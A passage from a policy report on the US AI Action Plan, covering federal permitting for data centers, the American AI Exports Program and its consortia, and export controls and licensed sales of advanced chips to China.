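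A 2023 Supreme Court ruling has probably helped developers more than the new wording has, because it greatly reduced the number of streams and wetlands that the Clean Water Act protects. *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (Willson, 2026), a POLITICO analysis of 95 Corps documents and permit records from January 2024 to June 2026, found at least 26 data centers using streamlined water permits and dozens more with no wetlands permit. In 2025 the EPA told its regulators to read the ruling even more narrowly. The developers of a 600-acre site in Milam County, Texas, for OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank then withdrew their permit request because the wetlands there no longer had federal protection.

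By early September 2026 the EPA and the Corps had proposed to narrow the law's definitions further (Walton, *Federal Water Tap, September 8, 2026*, 2026). The change could take months off projects near wetlands, according to Bisnow's *EPA Rule Change Speeds Up Wetland Projects* (2026), but developers would still have to follow state rules, which vary.

The half-acre limit for Nationwide Permit 39 still matters where federal protection remains. *OpenAI data center would fill 72 acres of wetlands* (Landers, 2026) reports that OpenAI needs permission to alter 72 acres of wetlands for a data center in Effingham County, Georgia. That is 144 times the limit.

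### Federal land and Biden's conditions

The order directs the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites for data centers, and the Defense Department to lease land on military bases through competition. President Biden's Executive Order 14141, which Trump's order revoked, had also offered federal sites to AI developers, but it required them to bring enough new clean power to match their data centers' needs, pay the full cost of building and running those centers, and meet labor standards.

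Trump's order revoked Biden's, including those conditions. It requires no clean power and makes gas and coal equipment eligible for support. The revocation changed little for data centers on private land, because Biden's conditions applied to federal sites.

The Energy Department named 16 possible sites in April 2025, three months before Trump's order, and later selected four of them for a first round, according to the Wilson Center. At Savannah River in South Carolina, a former nuclear weapons production site, the government chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease for a data center with its own power plant. As of August 27, 2026, Amentum had no final lease, and the project still needed permits and safety and security reviews.

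### The first FAST-41 data centers

In April 2026, the expansion of a QTS data center campus near Richmond, Virginia, became the first data center project with FAST-41 coverage. QTS, the developer, already runs four buildings there. The federal reviews should end in June 2027, according to the Permitting Dashboard's *QTS Richmond Technology Park Data Center 5 (RIC5)* (2026). QTS expects construction to begin by January 2028, according to the Permitting Council (2026).

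The next was the PORTS Technology Campus in Pike County, Ohio, at and around a former uranium enrichment plant, one of the 16 federal sites. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) describes a 10-gigawatt complex, a hundred times the order's minimum. SB Energy, the developer, is leasing federal land there, but the FAST-41 review now covers only two data center buildings on about 1,300 acres of private land next to the federal site.

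This part needs a Corps permit, and the Corps is preparing an environmental assessment before it decides. The loan rule would not have exempted the project from that review. FAST-41 made the project's delay public but did not prevent it. The Corps got an extension in September 2026, and the Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026) now lists January 29, 2027 as the estimated end of the process, about a month later than the earlier target.

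Ohio decides much of what remains. According to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026), the first 800 megawatts are due from 2028 and can rely largely on existing electrical infrastructure. Later phases need new power plants and about 50 miles of high-voltage line, and the Ohio Power Siting Board has to approve the line and the first gas plant. In July 2026 Ohio's environmental agency found the project's water-quality application incomplete and asked for more information, including on wetlands and endangered species.

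OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease for about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity at PORTS, but none of it is running yet. By the end of August 2026, the Wilson Center had found no completed data centers, delivered megawatts or measurable cuts in permitting time that it could attribute to the plan. Projects this size take years, so it is not surprising that no buildings were finished after 13 months. The lack of evidence on permitting times is a bigger problem for the administration, because faster permits are the order's main purpose.

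### Connecting to the grid

The order can help a developer get federal permits for a power line, but it does not change the rules for connecting to the grid. Before connecting a large data center, a utility has to find out whether existing lines and power plants can serve it, and may have to build more.

The plan deals with the grid separately. It recommends keeping power plants from closing early, carrying more electricity on existing lines and having large users manage their consumption when supplies are tight. It also recommends quickly connecting new plants that can run on demand, including nuclear and advanced geothermal ones.

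The Energy Department has since offered about $1.9 billion for grid improvements such as replacing a line's wires with ones that carry more power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets, ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers and other large users. Operators can defend their current rules, so the orders do not guarantee faster connections. The Wilson Center found no evidence that utilities had yet added transmission capacity or shortened the wait to connect.

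### What delays data centers most

Most projects probably lose more time to the grid and to state and local governments than to federal permits. For the dozens of data centers without a federal wetlands permit, there was little federal process to speed up. Industry leaders such as Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella repeatedly name energy as a bottleneck, and Google told the White House much the same before the plan came out.

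A project can also fail for lack of local approval. While QTS was getting federal help near Richmond, it was losing the Digital Gateway, a planned 22-million-square-foot complex beside a battlefield park in Northern Virginia. Landowners approached the county in late 2020, and the county approved the rezonings in December 2023. A state appeals court later voided them in a dispute over whether the county had given proper public notice, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). QTS ended the project in July 2026. FAST-41 could not have prevented this because it has no authority over county zoning.

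Other Virginia officials have become more skeptical too. In August 2026 the Fredericksburg city council voted 7–0 against rezoning land for two data center buildings, despite a projected $23.4 million in tax revenue (Kiser, 2026, *No Byte Tonight*). The next month Governor Abigail Spanberger limited both state assistance and expedited permitting for data centers (Obando, 2026, *Virginia's new data center rules raise questions for construction*).

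These are individual cases, mostly from one state, and they do not measure average delays. Federal permits can still delay a project on protected wetlands, as in Georgia, or on federal land. Willson reports that developers used to consider water permits the most onerous part of the process, and that just finding out which waters required a permit could take very long. Federal permitting is a smaller obstacle now partly because the Supreme Court had already removed much of it.

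### Environmental and price objections

Environmental groups object that the government is approving damage with too little scrutiny. NRDC's *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands* accuses the Corps of opening a "separate nationwide permit pathway" for data centers without studying their particular effects. That overstates the change, because the Corps only added data centers as an example in an existing permit. The Corps replies that the half-acre limit and its review of every notice keep the harm minimal, and builders must generally make up for wetland losses above a tenth of an acre. But these protections apply only where a project needs a permit and do not address a data center's air pollution or water use.

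The public can also lose its chance to object. Near Canton, Ohio, the Corps issued the only required federal permit for an Amazon-backed data center in August 2025 without inviting comments. One resident told Willson she learned of the project the following winter, when construction equipment was already on the site. The administration's general answer in the plan is that environmental permitting and other rules make it "almost impossible" to build AI infrastructure fast enough. That is a reason to shorten reviews, but not to leave neighbors uninformed. FAST-41 publishes timetables only for projects in the program.

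Another objection concerns the gas that will power many data centers. Plans for PORTS alone include 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation. In July 2026 environmental groups sued the Corps over its nationwide permit for oil and gas pipelines, arguing that it had skipped a required consultation on endangered species, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Army Corps Sued Again For Failing to Protect Waterways, Endangered Wildlife* (2026). A ruling against the Corps could delay the pipelines that new gas plants need, although the suit does not challenge the data center permit.

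Data centers can raise other customers' electricity bills in two ways. A utility may spread the cost of new lines across all its customers, and a large new buyer can push up the price of power if supply does not keep pace. In response, the administration wants to increase supply by keeping old plants open and building new ones. Emily Domenech, who runs the Permitting Council, said that PORTS would help by "growing the capacity of our electric grid". In March 2026 the administration also asked Congress to address data centers' effects on local communities.

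At PORTS, the utility AEP Ohio says the data center customer will pay for the transmission the site needs, which Data Center Frontier puts at about $4.2 billion. This protects other customers from the cost of the lines, but not from higher power prices if the new gas plants open late. The arrangement covers only this project, and the order does not require developers to pay for the grid upgrades their projects require.

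## How the plan promotes AI exports and restricts chips

In Pillar III of the plan, the White House mainly aims to get allies to build on American AI and to deny advanced computing power to adversaries, above all China. According to the plan, allies will turn to America's rivals if the United States does not meet their demand for AI. The two aims conflict when a buyer in a friendly country resells American chips to a Chinese company or rents it time on them.

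### What Executive Order 14320 set up

The export order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to establish the American AI Exports Program, now the American SI Exports Program. Consortia of companies propose full-stack export packages for foreign buyers, each covering computing hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The consortia must also name their target countries, explain who will build, own and operate the data centers, list the federal help they want, and comply with export controls. The secretary of commerce chooses among the proposals after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of OSTP.

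The order relies on existing programs and provides no new money. A group of agencies chaired by the secretary of state coordinates the programs. These include loans and loan guarantees from the Export-Import Bank, and equity investments, credit guarantees and political risk insurance from the International Development Finance Corporation. Political risk insurance could compensate an investor if, say, a foreign government seized a data center. Agencies can also pay for feasibility studies. The State Department's work includes helping partner countries adopt rules that suit American systems and analyzing foreign regulations that hold back American sellers.

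### From launch to selection

Commerce announced the program on October 21, 2025, the last day the order allowed (International Trade Administration, *Press Releases*, 2025). It then published a request for information in the Federal Register (2025) on how consortia should form, which foreign markets to consider and how to evaluate proposals. In November, Commerce extended the comment period at industry's request.

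The call for proposals ran from April 1 to June 30, 2026. Under the rules in the Federal Register (2026), applicants did not need a buyer, because Commerce wanted standing teams that could sell abroad at any time. An American company with export experience must lead each consortium as its "anchor member". No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. Americans must own at least 51% of the company behind each AI model, except that a consortium can use a foreign open-weight model if an American company deploys and supports it. The exception does not cover models from a country of concern, which rules out DeepSeek.

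Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States, but it can make exceptions. For example, a package whose hardware consists of $60 million in chips made in Taiwan and $40 million in American-made equipment would reach only 40%, but Commerce could still designate it in the national interest. Without that leeway, the rule could exclude many packages, because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips.

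Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce intended to decide on each one within 60 days of finding it complete, which would have been about mid-September for those filed on the last day. It named the first consortia on November 16. Nineteen companies lead the 33 consortia, several of them leading more than one, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). The leaders include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake.

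### One package, layer by layer

Salesforce, which sells business software, leads one of the 33 consortia. The table combines the layer definitions in the Commerce Department's *AI Consortia* with Stan's (2026) description of the package in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*.

| Layer | What it covers | Salesforce's package |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware | Data centers, chips, servers, storage, networking | Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud architecture, on US infrastructure |
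| 2. Data | Tools to collect, clean and manage data | Informatica, for data governance |
| 3. Models | Large general models or specialized ones | Salesforce's xGen models and models from other companies |
| 4. Security | Protection of models, data and infrastructure | No separate supplier named |
| 5. Applications | Products that apply AI to a real task | AI agents on the Agentforce platform |

The rules let one company supply several layers, so Salesforce may provide the security itself. A foreign tax office could use the package to answer taxpayers' questions. Informatica's tools would manage the office's records, an Agentforce agent would draft replies using an xGen model, and everything would run on Hyperforce. The tax office would rent a cloud service and own no chips. A full-stack package can therefore be much smaller than a new national data center, and Commerce said it would define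 the layers "expansively".

### What designation brings

Designation puts a package on a "menu" that American commercial diplomats show to foreign governments and companies. The consortium may also get introductions to foreign officials, referrals to federal lenders, and priority when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, reviews its license applications. That priority matters most to consortia that ship advanced chips and probably matters little to one that mainly sells cloud access.

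Designation doesn't come with a contract, and it doesn't guarantee a license, a loan or the government's support in any particular competition. Each lender applies its own standards, and Commerce can back a rival consortium or a company outside the program. If Salesforce finds a buyer that needs financing, Salesforce still has to persuade the lender, and the buyer can choose a Chinese offer instead.

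### The route for single deals

Commerce scheduled a second route to open on November 30, 2026, for "on-demand" consortia that companies form around a specific foreign deal. These consortia need to supply only the layers the deal requires. For instance, a hospital group with its own data center and medical software might buy only a model and the security for it.

Many buyers do not want a whole AI stack, but the executive order requires every proposal to cover all five layers, with no exception for single deals. Outside experts had asked for more flexibility. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended a modular approach to deciding which companies could take part. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* recommended packages of different sizes and cited a one-gigawatt data center planned by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 in Kenya, which had reportedly stalled.

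Commerce described both kinds of consortium in March, before applications opened, in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), so the second route was not a response to the first round's results. Under the April rules, a full-stack consortium had to cover every layer to be listed, but it did not have to sell all of them in every deal.

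### Would the deals happen anyway?

While applications were still open, Winter-Levy and Tawil argued in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) that the administration should treat the program as economic statecraft, not as a way to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) raises a similar doubt because AI companies' global sales channels seem to work mostly well. Companies might therefore take public help they don't need, or the government might claim credit for sales it did not cause.

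The November selections partly support this criticism. Microsoft and IBM have sold abroad for decades, and Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The rules made such choices likely because an anchor member must already have international experience. They also set no cap on designations and require no evidence that a package would fail without federal help. Commerce did not include 45 of the 78 applications in its first designations, so selection was not automatic, but the rules do not require it to publish its reasons.

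Still, a company with 30 government customers could lose the next one to Huawei, and federal financing might prevent that. The rules favor but do not require proposals for markets where American help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. CNAS wanted to concentrate public resources on similar "swing markets", where companies may invest too little for the country's strategic importance. The program succeeds if the consortia win contracts in such places that they would otherwise have lost, but three weeks after the selections it was too early to tell.

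Large chip sales can also go ahead without the exports program. On November 23 the Commerce Department (2026) agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. It announced this as a deal with Qatar's government and did not mention the program.

### Influence for one side, dependence for the other

Supporters expect exports to bring more than revenue. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that American standards for developing and using AI will spread with the technology, and that making the products in the United States will create jobs. A vetted package could also help a foreign government that lacks the engineers to combine chips, models and security from a dozen suppliers. GPPi finds broad support for the program in comments from potential participants, but these companies stand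 to benefit from it.

The drawback for foreign buyers is dependence on Washington. Michael Kratsios promised partners a "trusted, sovereign AI stack" when Commerce opened its call for proposals, according to the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). Ten weeks later, on June 12, 2026, Commerce imposed the temporary limits on foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it could not sort users by nationality in real time. The shutdown lasted 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Foreign customers thus lost a service because of a decision by the department that promotes American AI to them.

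NYU DRI's *America's AI Export Strategy* warns that the United States will lose deals, some of them to China, if it dismisses allies' concerns about sovereignty. It recommends that Washington accept other countries' right to regulate and tax AI as long as they do not discriminate.

As its one concession on this point, the program lets a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" supply the models or most of the hardware in exceptional cases, but only in a package for its own country. The Qatar deal, by contrast, allots up to 100,000 of the chips to QAI, the country's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centers in Qatar that American companies operate. This makes diversion easier to prevent, but it leaves most of the computing power under American management.

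### The plan's restrictions on chips

To catch smuggled chips, the plan recommends exploring features that help show where a chip is. One method measures how quickly a chip responds to a signal from a server at a known location. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometers away. The plan also recommends closer monitoring of end users in countries where the risk is high that buyers will pass chips on to adversaries.

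Monitoring has advanced further than location checks. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Exporters already needed a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could often rent the same chips in data centers abroad. Now exporters also need a license if they know that a data center will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

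Data centers, chip factories and exporters must check who owns or controls their customers. A data center that already serves customers that require a license has 90 days to get one. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. If a Malaysian company wants American chips for a data center in Malaysia, its supplier needs a license, regardless of who the company's customers are. An American cloud company building a data center there is exempt from this requirement if it meets reporting conditions, but the restriction on serving Chinese customers still applies. The exports program offers priority in export reviews, which should make it more valuable in these five countries to consortia with local buyers.

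BIS's summary of the rule does not include location checks, or the controls on components of chipmaking equipment that the plan had recommended. The United States and its allies restrict sales of many complete chipmaking machines but not of many of their subsystems, so a Chinese manufacturer can buy parts and build its own machine. The November rule instead gives chip designers in restricted places fewer ways to show that a foreign factory may make advanced chips for them. It also formally repeals Biden's system of country tiers, which the government had never enforced.

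### Pressure on allies and international bodies

The plan calls for allies to match American export controls. If their companies sell what American companies cannot, it suggests using secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to some foreign goods made with American technology. In the November rule, BIS threatens import restrictions and tougher licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. The threat could discourage smuggling, but it does not make the Netherlands or Japan, whose companies sell chipmaking machines, adopt identical controls.

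The State Department also offers allies better access to trade through Pax Silica, a set of economic security agreements it created in 2025. In August 2026, the department launched a program to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

The plan is more critical of international bodies that work on AI governance, such as the United Nations and the OECD. It objects to burdensome regulations, vague codes of conduct and Chinese influence over standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It does not recommend leaving these bodies, but calls on the State and Commerce departments to use America's position in them to argue for innovation and against authoritarian influence.

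### Chip sales to China

The administration has meanwhile allowed more chip sales to China. In July 2025, the same month it released the plan, it agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, which it had blocked in April. Nvidia agreed in August to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government.

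In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing applications to sell chips of this class to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The performance score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000 and does not qualify.

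Permission to export the H200 to China did not guarantee sales. According to an article in Lawfare, Beijing wanted to steer demand toward Chinese manufacturers, so it discouraged Chinese labs from buying the chip, even though it was better than the domestic ones available to them.

Critics think the sales contradict the plan, which says that denying adversaries advanced computing power is a matter of national security. Phenomenal World (2025) described national security experts' anger over the H20 three months after the plan came out. *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”* (Fedasiuk, 2026) supports exporting American computing power, but not to China. Every H200 that a Chinese lab buys adds to what it can train and run, even if American labs have better chips.

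The administration replies that it is withholding the best chips from China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in July 2025 that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers reliant on American technology. On this view, a complete ban would leave the Chinese market to Huawei and encourage Chinese developers to write software for Huawei's chips.

The sales do not violate any of the plan's recommended actions, because none sets a performance limit or forbids selling a particular chip. They are much harder to reconcile with the plan's reasoning, since the H200 is advanced enough to need a license. Beijing's reluctance weakens both sides' arguments, because it limits how much computing power China gains from the sales but also suggests that the Chinese government will not let its labs become dependent on American chips. The policy also creates a diplomatic problem, because the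 administration is asking allies to give up sales to China while Nvidia seeks licenses to sell there.
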